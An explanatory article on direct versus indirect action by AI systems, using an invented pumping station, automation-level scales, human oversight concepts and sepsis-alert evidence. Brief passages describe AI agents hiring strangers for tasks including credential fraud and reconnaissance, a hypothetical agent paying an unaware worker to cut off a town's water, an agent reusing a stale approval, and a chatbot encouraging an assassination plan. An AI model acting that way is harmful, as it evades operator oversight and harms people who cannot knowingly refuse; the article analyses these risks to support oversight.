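# Direct and indirect action by AI systems: advising operators, acting on computers and controlling machines

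## How an AI system's output comes to affect the world

An artificial intelligence (AI) system affects the world through its output. Often a person reads the output and acts on it, as when a doctor follows a suggested diagnosis. In other cases software or machinery carries out the output, as when a program deletes a file or a robot arm lifts a crate. The operator is the person who receives the output or supervises the system's actions while it is in use. Engineers were already classifying ways to divide work between operators and computers in the 1970s, and much of today's vocabulary comes from them.

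### From output to effect

An AI model on its own produces only data. An invented water pumping station illustrates how that data can affect the world. Two electric pumps lift treated water to a tank on a hill, which feeds a town. Sensors measure the tank's level, the flow in the main and the temperature of each pump's bearings. Real utilities face the same choices about how to use AI. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, the Australian Signals Directorate, covers AI in this kind of control system. The risks it lists include process models that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes.

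Suppose the bearing on pump 2 begins to overheat. Software collects the latest readings and converts them into a form the model can take, either a row of numbers or a passage of text. The model computes an output from this input and its parameters, which are numbers set during training. The output might be 0.93, an estimated probability that the bearing will fail today, or, from a language model, a few lines of text. So far the output exists only in a computer's memory, so the pump is still running and the operator hasn't seen it.

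The code around the model determines what happens next. One program might compare 0.93 with a threshold of 0.9 and turn a box on the operator's screen red. Another might text the engineer on call. The output might also be a tool call, a structured command that a model uses to make other software do something. Here it could be a function's name, "set pump speed", and two values, "pump 2" and "0". The receiving program runs the function, which writes a new setting to the station's controller. The water slows only at the last step, when the controller cuts the current to the pump's motor. The motor is an actuator, a device that turns a signal into a physical change, as valves and heaters also do.

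*How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the usual cycle. The developer's application sends the model a user's message and a list of available tools. The model's reply contains one or more tool calls and a marker that it has stopped to use them. The application runs the tools, adds the results to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for another reason. If an operator asks why the tank is low, the system could therefore search the sensor log, query the maintenance database and send a command to a valve before the operator sees any reply.

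As Anthropic says, the model never runs anything itself. This is little reassurance if the application executes every request automatically, because a request then has the same practical effect on a pump as a command. Who runs the code matters more. For most tools, the developer runs it and can insert an approval step, where the system must wait for a person's consent before it acts. But Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and these operations have usually finished by the time the developer's application receives a record of them.

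When a model outputs "stop pump 2", the words can be a suggestion to an operator in one installation and stop the pump directly in another. It therefore helps to distinguish the model from the system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a neural-network model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The paper discusses a Chinese case in which the developers of an app called AlienChat were convicted of producing obscene material. The court held them at fault, rather than the underlying model's developer, because parts of the app outside the model had elicited the material.

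### What the official definition covers

Most legal and technical definitions of an AI system derive from the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Under its current definition, explained in the OECD's *What is AI?*, an AI system is a machine-based system that, in pursuit of explicit or implicit objectives, works out from its input what outputs to produce and how. These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, "can influence physical or virtual environments".

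Member countries approved this version in November 2023, according to the OECD's explanatory memorandum (2024). The older text referred to predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing" real or virtual environments. The revision added "content", which covers generated text and images, and changed "influencing" to "can influence", so the capacity to affect an environment is enough.

That list includes both recommendations and decisions. A program that advises the operator to stop pump 2 is therefore an AI system on the same terms as one that stops the pump itself, even though the advice affects the pump only if a person acts on it. The European Union's AI Act uses nearly the same words and requires some independence from human involvement. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the example of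 an expert system that produces a recommendation on its own from input a person has supplied, and treat this as enough independence.

The definition excludes some systems that act without human involvement. The European Commission leaves out systems that run only on rules people have written, so it would presumably exclude a float switch that starts a pump, unsupervised, whenever the water drops below a mark. The legal distinction between AI and other automation therefore depends little on whether a system advises or acts.

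### Six forms of output at one station

For that difference one has to look at what the output reaches. The overheating bearing could lead to any of these:

- An alert, or notification. The screen shows that the bearing on pump 2 is at 95 °C and rising. It does not propose a response.
- A recommendation. The screen proposes moving the load to pump 1 before the evening peak, and the operator is meant to decide.
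- Information fetched or sent. The system retrieves the pump's repair history for the operator, or emails a contractor, or posts a low-pressure notice for residents. Sending or publishing to anyone other than the operator is dissemination.
- A change to a computer system. The system raises the temperature at which the alarm sounds, or disables a login account that somebody seems to be misusing. A series of such actions, when it probes, defends, changes or damages computers or networks, is a cyber operation.
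- On-site control. Software on a computer inside the station adjusts the pump's speed every second, and carries on if the internet connection fails.
- Remote control. Software in a distant data centre sends the same speed commands over a network, which can delay them, lose them or let an intruder alter them.

An alert or a recommendation affects the world indirectly because a person who is free to do otherwise must act on it. A command that sets a pump's speed is direct action when no such person stands between the command and its effect. The boundary takes some care to draw, and physical consequences are a poor guide to it. For example, raising the temperature at which the pump's bearing alarm sounds moves no water, but the next operator may then hear nothing until the bearing seizes.

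### Ten levels and four functions

The older engineering account began with *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Computers had become small and cheap enough to take over part of the work, but nobody could yet build a robot to do all of it, so designers had to decide how much to hand over. The ten levels of automation that go back to this report became the standard way to describe that choice. The table applies them to pump 2.

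| Level | Who does what | When the bearing on pump 2 overheats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help | The operator notices the heat and stops the pump |
| 2 | The computer sets out all the options | The screen lists stop, slow down, switch pumps, carry on |
| 3 | The computer narrows them to a few | The screen lists slow down and switch pumps |
| 4 | The computer suggests one | The screen proposes switching to pump 1 |
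| 5 | The computer acts if the person approves | The switch happens once the operator confirms |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes in time | The switch happens in 60 seconds unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | The computer acts, then has to report it | The switch happens and a message follows |
| 8 | The computer acts and reports only if asked | The operator must look in the log to find out |
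| 9 | The computer acts and determines whether to report | A message follows only if the software selects the event for reporting |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts regardless of the person | The switch happens and the operator has no say |

This table has no level for alerts. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 2 it already lists possible actions. The levels describe who makes and carries out a choice, but much useful automation happens before there is a choice to make.

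Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can sit at a different point on each. At a pumping station, sensors might gather all the readings and a model might predict failures automatically, while the operator still chooses the response and turns the valve by hand. In other cases, an operator picks "switch pumps" and a program carries out the twelve steps involved.

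The step from analysing to deciding is easy to miss. According to the textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025), the difference is that any decision contains assumptions about costs and values, openly or not. An estimate that the pump has a 30% chance of failing today is analysis. A rule that stops the pump at 30% is a decision, because somebody has judged, perhaps without noticing, how bad a wrecked bearing is compared with dry taps. The chapter also shows that systems with the same purpose can be at different levels. A cockpit system that recommends a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground, and that the pilot may ignore, is at level 4. One that takes over when the pilot fails to act is somewhere from level 5 to level 8, depending on how long it waits and what it tells the pilot.

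### The trouble with a single scale

The ten levels became far more popular than the four functions. This made Sheridan uneasy, and he remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions "more seriously than were expected". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman quotes that remark in the best-known criticism of the levels, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He objects that on a single line from human control to full automation, more of one must mean less of the other. The six levels commonly used for self-driving cars also run along a single line, and the same objection applies to newer scales for AI agents.

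Shneiderman proposes separate axes for how much the computer does and how much control the person has. A surgical robot can score high on both, because its automation lets the surgeon cut more precisely. A mousetrap scores low on both. An airbag rightly scores high on automation and low on control, because nobody could approve its deployment in time. The Boeing 737 MAX is the warning example. Its automatic flight-control system, MCAS, relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, the manual did not describe the system, and pilots had no training in how to override it. Documentation and training would have given pilots more control without reducing automation, a change that is hard to express on a ten-step scale. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the argument and adds that too much human control also carries risks.

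Shneiderman's design argument rests largely on examples and does not establish how often designers can achieve high automation and high control together. It is also a stronger objection to the popular scale than to the four functions described by Parasuraman and colleagues. Their stated aim was to work out which functions to automate and how far, with the effect on human performance as the main test, though Shneiderman thinks the four functions still suggest that full automation is the goal.

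Some experimental evidence supports looking at functions separately. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an older study of people doing a dynamic control task, performance was significantly worse when person and computer generated the options jointly than when either did so alone. On a single scale, the joint arrangement would lie between the other two, so one would expect its results to do the same. Automating the choice among options lowered workload and improved operators' awareness of the situation, but performance rose only slightly.

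The scale also leaves out what the output acts on, which matters for the six forms. A system that posts a notice to residents and a system that opens a valve are both at level 7 if they tell the operator afterwards.

### In, on and out of the loop

A simpler vocabulary describes only the person's position. A human is in the loop if a person must approve each action before it happens. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself but a person can watch and interrupt it. A human is out of the loop if a person can do neither in time. Like the typology in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), a study of defence and transport, these terms classify human control rather than the machine's sophistication.

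On the older scale, a human is in the loop at level 5 and out of it at level 10. At level 6, it depends on whether the human has enough time to veto the action. If the station's software allows 60 seconds for a veto and the engineer on call needs five minutes to reach a phone, the engineer is out of the loop despite the cancel button. An early example of a human properly on the loop is an experimental arm at MIT, from the undersea work of the 1970s. The arm could run a stored program that unscrewed a nut and dropped it in a box, and the operator could press a stop button or take over the control stick at any moment.

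These positions apply to individual actions, so one pumping station can have all of them. The operator must approve a new pumping schedule before it takes effect. The system makes small changes to pump speed while the operator watches the trend on a screen. When a pressure surge hits the main, the relief valve opens in a fraction of a second, and the operator reads about it afterwards.

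## What makes an action direct or indirect

A recommendation to stop pump 2 differs from a command that stops it because a person has to act on the recommendation. It is less clear what that person must be able to do, since a clerk who forwards a command without reading it also stands between the AI system and the pump. Three tests can distinguish direct from indirect action: the number of causal steps from output to effect, the medium the output works in (words, computers or matter), and whether somebody in between could have refused. The tests often give the same result, but when they don't, an organisation can think it has a safeguard when it has none.

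### Counting causal steps

On the simplest view, an action is direct if its effect follows in one step, and each further step makes it less direct. This makes some sense, because something or someone might interrupt the chain at any step.

Directness is hard to measure by counting steps, because steps have no natural size. The chain from an AI system's tool call to pump 2's motor stopping could be five steps or fifty, depending on how finely one divides it. If the system instead tells an operator to stop pump 2, and the operator presses a button wired to the motor, there may be fewer steps. A strict count could therefore rank the advice as more direct than the automatic shutdown.

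Lawyers have tried to define "direct" by counting causal steps. Under the law of war, civilians lose their protection against attack while they take a "direct" part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed in its 2009 guidance that the harm must come about "in one causal step". By this test, making ammunition in a factory is indirect. The ICRC had to add to the test to cover other cases. A mine that explodes days later still causes harm directly, as does a missile steered from far away. Few of the participants in a drone strike would cause the harm on their own, so the ICRC also includes anyone whose act is an integral part of a coordinated operation. An unbroken chain of events between an act and the harm is not enough to make the act direct, so planting a bomb is direct but assembling it in a workshop is not.

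Schmitt (2010) argued in *Deconstructing Direct Participation in Hostilities* that "one causal step" cannot be taken literally. Battlefield intelligence may need analysis and has to reach the troops before it has any effect, yet gathering it is undeniably direct participation. Schmitt would drop the one-step requirement and keep only the integral-part test. That test suits the legal purpose of identifying contributions close enough to the fighting, but it works poorly for AI. Software that recommends drug doses may be integral to every treatment on a ward even though a doctor can reject each dose.

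### Sorting by medium

Whether an AI system works through words, software or a robot affects what can be done after a mistake. For example, a backup can restore a deleted file but not a spilled chemical. The medium alone does not determine whether an action is direct, though it is natural to think that words only influence people, robots act, and software falls somewhere in between.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) bases part of a rating scale on this idea. It distinguishes simulated environments, physical environments, and "mediated" ones, in which an AI agent can affect the outside world only through people. The paper combines the type of environment with the size of the agent's impact to give a score from E.0 to E.5, which it offers as rough guidance. An agent with a small impact in a physical environment scores E.3, the same as one with an intermediate impact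 in a mediated environment. An agent that trades shares on its own fits none of the three environments well, because the market is real, no person mediates, and no tangible object moves. Yet one of the paper's examples of a big difference in causal impact is between an AI adviser that can only recommend trades and one that executes them. The two work in the same medium and differ in whether a person has to make the trade.

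Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, classify robots and AI agents by how deeply they engage in cyber, physical, social and thinking dimensions. They put industrial robot arms and recommendation algorithms in the same tier because neither has much of a social role. This may be reasonable for product liability, which is the tier's purpose, but it doesn't separate direct from indirect action. A robot arm can move without anyone's approval, while a recommended film doesn't play until someone chooses it.

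The medium also affects how people use the word "direct". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a loop of three functions. Sensing takes in information about the environment, decision-making maps that information to a response, and intervention carries out the response. The next round of sensing picks up what the intervention changed. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches on the heating and then reads the temperature again. AI can perform any one of these functions or, in a self-driving car, all three.

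Under intervention, Chin and colleagues discuss robots and then cyberattack, which they call a "somewhat indirect" way for AI to intervene because the attacker needs no physical access to actuators. Their example is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran and was not known to involve AI. Stuxnet reached the centrifuges by a roundabout route, but once it controlled them, its commands caused the damage without any person acting in between. In the same passage, Chin and colleagues also describe Stuxnet as showing how software can "directly control" physical systems.

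Elsewhere, the paper uses "direct" in a more useful sense. A delivery company sets rules and bonuses rather than controlling its drivers at every moment, and the drivers, who have their own goals, choose what to do. The company's influence is indirect because it depends on other people's choices.

### Asking who could refuse

Some AI researchers already define directness by whether people are involved. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) uses "directness of impact" for the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without human mediation or intervention. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) adopts almost the same wording. This definition easily handles the share trades and the centrifuges, but it gives too much weight to the person in the middle, because someone who only carries a sealed envelope could count as mediating.

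A stricter version of the test counts an action as indirect only if the person could knowingly refuse, which takes information, time and authority. A technician who sees only a reference number lacks the information, and a dispatcher with two seconds per item lacks the time. A warehouse worker who will be fired for questioning an instruction has no real authority, even if company policy grants it.

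Under this definition, an AI system acts directly when its output has an effect without a person in between who could knowingly refuse it. It acts indirectly when the effect occurs only because a person, free to do otherwise, acts on the output. English criminal law applies a similar test, under which another person's act breaks the chain of causation only if it is free, deliberate and informed (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Field 2026 EWCA Crim 413 press summary*, 2026).

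As a working definition, an AI system's action is indirect if a person can still catch a mistake in the output before it takes effect, and direct otherwise. The main practical reason for separating advice from action is to know whether anyone has that chance. The number of steps and the medium are at best clues to this. The person also has to be involved after the system produces the output. Somebody who told an agent last week to "keep the tank full" agreed to a goal but has not seen the command the agent is about to send.

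Nobody can apply this definition by inspecting the software alone, because whether an action is direct also depends on staffing, screens and managers. Some cases will be unclear, since what counts as "enough time" is a matter of judgement. The definition also does not settle who is to blame. Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system agentic shifts no responsibility away from the people who build and deploy it, and the same is true of calling its action direct.

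### Five hard cases

The table gives the result of each test. For the causal-step test, a person's act counts as an extra step but the software's internal relays do not, which already changes the test in its favor.

| Case | Causal steps | Medium | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system acts unless someone vetoes within ten seconds | Direct | Depends on whether it changes data or moves a machine | Usually direct |
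| An operator clicks "accept" on everything | Indirect | Indirect, since the output is a proposal in words | Indirect if the operator had a real chance to refuse, otherwise direct |
| An engineer runs AI-written code unread | Indirect | Unclear, since code is text until it runs | Indirect for effects that a feasible reading would have revealed, direct for the rest |
| An AI pays a stranger to do a physical task | Indirect | Indirect, since the AI sends only words and money | Indirect for what the stranger understands, direct for what the stranger cannot know |
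| An AI chooses what the operator sees | Indirect | Indirect | Direct for the display itself, and for consequences of hiding what the operator cannot otherwise learn |

Ten seconds to veto an action may be enough for a crane driver with a hand on the stop switch, but not for a controller with forty other alarms. If the operator is away, an approval step holds the action back, but under a veto the action goes ahead as if the operator had agreed. A veto therefore makes an action indirect only when somebody sees the proposal in time, understands it and lets it run, because knowingly letting it run counts as acting on the output.

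Two operators may both click "accept" on everything. One has a clear screen, ample time and the backing of management, but trusts the system and has stopped checking. This is a bad habit, but the operator could still refuse, so the resulting actions are indirect. The other gets a new item every four seconds and has no real chance to refuse, so the resulting actions are direct. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes several ways to put an operator in the second position, such as approval prompts that are too frequent, too technical or timed after the meaningful decision.

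Under this definition, an action still counts as indirect if the operator can refuse it but never refuses anything. If the classification depended on how carefully the operator looked each time, the same button could be direct one day and indirect the next. Designers can give operators the opportunity to refuse but can't guarantee that they'll use it, so an indirect action isn't necessarily a supervised one. An organisation that wants to know whether its operators are checking has to test them, for instance with an occasional proposal that is plainly wrong.

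Directness is a property of each effect, so the same output can have both direct and indirect effects. Suppose an engineer asks for a script to delete old sensor logs and runs its forty lines without reading them. The script also deletes the pumps' calibration file. The engineer could have found the line that does this by reading the script for two minutes, so the loss is indirect. Suppose instead that the same line is in a program of forty thousand lines that a manager wants live by noon. The engineer can still refuse to run the program but has no realistic chance of finding and refusing the deletion, so the loss of the file is direct.

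AI agents can already hire strangers through RentAHuman, an online marketplace where they can post paid tasks for people. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) quotes a listing, written in an agent's voice, for someone to meet its user at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) collected the 303 public listings active on February 20, 2026, and describes how software can search for workers by skill and location, book them, and pay them from escrow when the task is complete. Zhu and Cai report that the study traced 99 of the listings to software channels and found credential fraud, impersonation and reconnaissance among the tasks posted on the site.

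Much of this work takes place offline. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 task listings from a May 31 snapshot, nearly all from RentAHuman, and found that 48.5% called for physical action. The share calling for physical action, proof of location or repeated monitoring was 75.0% among listings from accounts labelled as agents or bots and 55.3% among those from accounts labelled human. The sample was not random, and the labels come from the platform. The figures do not show how many tasks an AI conceived, because a person can also post through a script.

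Krook argues that hiring gives AI agents indirect physical capabilities well before advanced robotics does, and that the people they hire might not know they are taking part in a crime. Whether they know affects whether the agent's action is direct. The person delivering the Pepsi understands the errand and can decline it, so the delivery is indirect. If an agent pays someone to close an unmarked valve for "routine maintenance" and a town loses its water, the worker could have refused to turn the valve, but could not knowingly have refused to cut off the town. The loss of water is therefore a direct effect, though it sounds odd to call it that when a person turned the valve. The ICRC takes a similar view of a driver who unknowingly carries a remote-controlled bomb, who is not "doing something" in any meaningful sense. Even a hired person who understands the task is a limited safeguard for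 the AI's own operator, who may not hear of it until afterwards.

When an AI system selects what the operator sees, it acts on the sensing function in Chin and colleagues' loop. Their example is recommender systems, which filter what a voter learns about the world before the voter decides anything. At the pumping station, a system that sorts alarms might put the bearing warning on page four. The operator has the authority and the time to stop the pump, but doesn't know there is a reason to. The order of the alarms is a direct effect because nobody approves it. The wrecked bearing is also a direct effect if the operator had no other practical way to learn of the heat. The damage is indirect if there is a gauge on the wall, or if the operator knows that the full list is one click away. Without some limit like this, all advice would count as direct action, because every summary leaves something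 out.

### Autonomy, capability, persistence and severity

Directness and autonomy are different, though easy to confuse. Chan and colleagues regard autonomy as the nearest everyday equivalent of directness, but say that it also overlaps with their three other characteristics: pursuing an objective, planning over a long period, and working out how to reach a goal without detailed instructions. A voice assistant that turns on a lamp on request acts directly with hardly any autonomy. A research agent that spends six hours choosing its own sources has a lot of autonomy, but the conclusions in its report change nothing until somebody uses them.

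Direct action doesn't require much capability. A thermostat acts directly when it switches on a heater, while even the most capable model can only give advice if it isn't connected to anything it can control. Whether a system acts directly is also independent of how long it keeps acting. A system can erase a database in a second with one command, or advise the same manager every morning for ten years.

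Whether an action is direct doesn't determine how severe its outcome is. Turning on the lamp is direct but trivial. Krook recounts the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered royal grounds with a crossbow intending to kill the Queen. A chatbot, which produced only words, had called his plan "very wise", and the judge found that its encouragement was part of the reason he acted.

Zhu and Cai make a related complaint about the phrase "more agentic". People use it for a stronger model, richer software around the model, a longer-running task, or access to an environment where more is at stake, and none of these implies the others. An organisation can give a weak model very broad credentials. The review therefore describes systems along three dimensions:

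- Delegated authority is what the system may change and whose permission it needs. It runs from recommending, through reversible action under approval, to changing things directly.
- Temporal persistence is how far goals, memory, credentials and obligations carry over. It runs from a single response, through tasks that can pause and resume, to recurring duties.
- Environmental coupling is how closely actions connect to things that matter outside the system. It runs from a simulation that someone can reset, through limited live services, to social and physical settings where effects are hard to reverse.

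An agent that reorganises test files every night in an isolated copy of a company's software has high authority and persistence but low coupling. If it had access to the live customer database instead, only the coupling would change. The review is a critical reading of selected work up to August 2026, so it can't establish how common each combination of authority, persistence and coupling is. It finds better evidence that AI systems have gained new ways to act than that they complete tasks reliably, recover from errors or stay within their authority.

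Directness is most closely related to delegated authority, but a system's formal permissions may not show whether people can actually refuse its actions. A system that may only recommend still acts directly if approval of its recommendations is a formality. Zhu and Cai recognise this when they write that asking for approval after an irreversible act is "notification rather than control". Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, likewise insist on separating recommendation, decision and execution.

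The gap between formal approval and actual human control can widen when an agent keeps its access over time. Suppose a manager approves an agent's plan for ordering chlorine in March, and the agent keeps its credentials. In November it places an order under the same approval, although the supplier has changed and the storage tank is out of service. The manager knowingly agreed only to the March order, and nobody was in a position to refuse the November one, so the November order is direct action even though there is a signed approval on file.

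## Notifying an operator

A notification informs an operator of a current or predicted condition without recommending a response. For example, "bearing on pump 2 likely to fail today" is a notification. The label on the screen doesn't reliably show whether an output is a notification or a recommendation. *Development to implementation to evaluation* (2026) describes a trial in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The "alert" in that trial is a recommendation because it prompts doctors to change an order from one intravenous fluid to another.

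An alarm with only one trained response is harder to classify. Suppose a chlorine detector at the pumping station sounds a horn, and staff are trained to leave the site when they hear it, without weighing up options. The horn is still a notification, because the instruction to leave comes from the drill. If the utility decides that staff should shelter indoors instead, it can change the drill without changing the detector. The horn is wrong if there is no chlorine, but a loudspeaker message to leave by the east gate can be wrong even when the leak is real, because the gas may be drifting east. Still, whoever sets the detector's threshold also decides, in practice, when the site empties, so that setting deserves as much care as a recommendation would.

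### Setting the threshold

Most AI alarms sound when a score rises above a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of real faults that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of fault-free checks that do. Both can look excellent even when most alarms are false, but the operator answering them mainly notices what share are true.

Suppose the software makes 10,000 checks on a utility's pumps, and 10 of them coincide with a real fault. The sensitivity is 90% and the false alarm rate is 1%.

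| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No fault | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

The operator gets about 109 alarms, of which 9 (about 8%) are real. In general, if *p* is the share of checks with a fault, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The share of alarms that are real is low because faults are rare. Perfect sensitivity would raise it only to 9%. If faults were ten times as common, nearly half of the same software's alarms would be real. With faults this rare, half the alarms will be real only if the false alarm rate falls to about 0.09%.

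An alarm that is right 8% of the time may still be worth having. If inspecting a pump costs $50 and replacing a wrecked one costs $50,000, 109 inspections cost about $5,500 and could prevent $450,000 of damage. This calculation assumes the operator keeps responding to alarms even after 100 false ones.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults. A higher threshold might cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% and the sensitivity to 70%. The operator would then get 17 alarms, 7 of them real, and 3 faults would go unreported. A lower threshold might catch nearly every fault but have a false alarm rate of 5%. That would produce about 500 false alarms, and only about 2% of all alarms would be real.

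Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, show the same trade-off in the records of 48,790 admissions to a South Korean hospital. Their software, which some of them develop commercially, scores ward patients from 0 to 100 for the risk of cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Alarms per 100 patient-days | Average warning |
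|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 78% | 16% | 19.2 | 255 minutes |
| 29 | 59% | 5% | 6.4 | 219 minutes |
| 60 | 19% | 0.3% | 0.7 | 147 minutes |

Youden's index, a standard statistical formula, gives a cutoff of 15, but it doesn't account for how rare the event is or how many nurses are on shift. Jang and colleagues instead started with a limit of 3 to 10 alarms per 100 patient-days, taken from earlier work, and chose a cutoff of 29. The higher cutoff lowers sensitivity by nearly 20 percentage points and shortens the warning by about half an hour. Because the study used old records, it could not test whether nurses respond better to 6 alarms than to 19.

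### Sepsis alerts in use

The Epic Sepsis Model, from the US health-records company Epic Systems, scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Its area under the curve, roughly the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

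Only 12% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts were true, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic, which had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The results differed partly because Epic had dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician ordered antibiotics or tests. The Michigan team left out scores that came after a clinician had stepped in, when even an accurate alert is no longer useful. The model identified only 183 patients whose clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, or 7% of those with sepsis.

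Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it during 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, and it performed better than the first version at all four. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copies another's threshold could get very different results.

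These figures may slightly overstate the model's performance. A case counted as sepsis only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, and a live alert can prompt those orders, though recorded sepsis rates didn't change when the new version arrived. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided this problem by studying 31,951 stays in a Boston-area hospital network while the software ran silently, so its alerts couldn't prompt orders. When alerts were counted once per patient, 14.5% were true. But clinicians can see more than one alert per patient, and when Tuttle and colleagues checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, only 4% were true, or 24 false alerts for every true one. They used the model without local tuning, which probably made it less accurate, but Wong and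 colleagues' tuned versions also needed 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

### When staff stop responding

Alarm fatigue occurs when people respond less to alarms after too many have been false or unhelpful. It has happened repeatedly in hospitals. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes an emergency department where clinicians disengaged from an early rule-based tool because of its false positives. The designers of its replacement chose a threshold to avoid this, and the tool then caught 76% of cases, short of their 80% target. The University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses complained of too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, which describes the pause, adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive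 when staff and beds are short.

In a Korean trial, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), software flagged 2,906 ward admissions as high-risk, and clinicians reassessed or treated 48.4% of them within 24 hours. Responding was optional, and some doctors may have looked at the chart and reasonably done nothing, so the non-response rate does not measure alert fatigue. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the patients who got a response and 2.07% of the others. This is weak evidence that responding helped, because clinicians chose which patients to respond to and the trial did not assign responses at random. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on alerts from the sepsis system TREWS within three hours than when alerts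 went unaddressed, but the same doubt applies.

The usual remedy is to mute an alarm for some hours after it sounds. Wong and colleagues recommend this because an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts in their simulation, though it did not make them more accurate. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, the same mute lowered the area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.53, which is close to chance. Patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off a false alert early, and the mute then hides the later alert that matters. Before a hospital switches on a mute, it can replay past cases to see which alerts the mute would have hidden.

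### Whether warnings help patients

A model can predict sepsis well without changing patients' care or outcomes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies, only three of which measured care or patient outcomes after an alert.

The best recent result comes from a 2025 trial of CONCERN, a warning system that works from nurses' records. The trial randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch puts mortality at 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that CONCERN partly detects a worry that a nurse already has and makes it visible to the rest of the team. A model that reads only vital signs may therefore not do as well.

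Other randomised evidence shows smaller effects. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reports that an AI sepsis alert in a Thai hospital raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median wait fell by only four minutes.

RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, reported a larger change in 11 hospitals after it began sending alerts straight to rapid response teams, the critical-care staff who attend deteriorating patients. Deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share of stays with a team call-out rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, the change may partly reflect trends already under way. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025), which used data on 718,000 English patients, found that mortality odds fell everywhere after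 hospitals introduced sepsis screening, but that the fall was significant in only two of three hospital groups after adjusting for such trends.

It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from AI. The SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia used a simple bedside rule with no machine learning, and its alerts reduced deaths within 90 days among 60,055 patients, as Solomon reported in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024). Alerting someone who has to respond may matter as much as the quality of the prediction. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* lists overuse of antibiotics, more kidney replacement therapy and more *C. difficile* infections as possible harms of SCREEN. A false alarm can harm the patient as well as waste a nurse's time.

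### Silence is not an all-clear

An alarm may stay quiet because nothing is wrong, or because the score fell just short of the threshold, a sensor died, somebody muted the alarm, or the message went to a phone in a locker. Most screens don't show the operator which of these happened.

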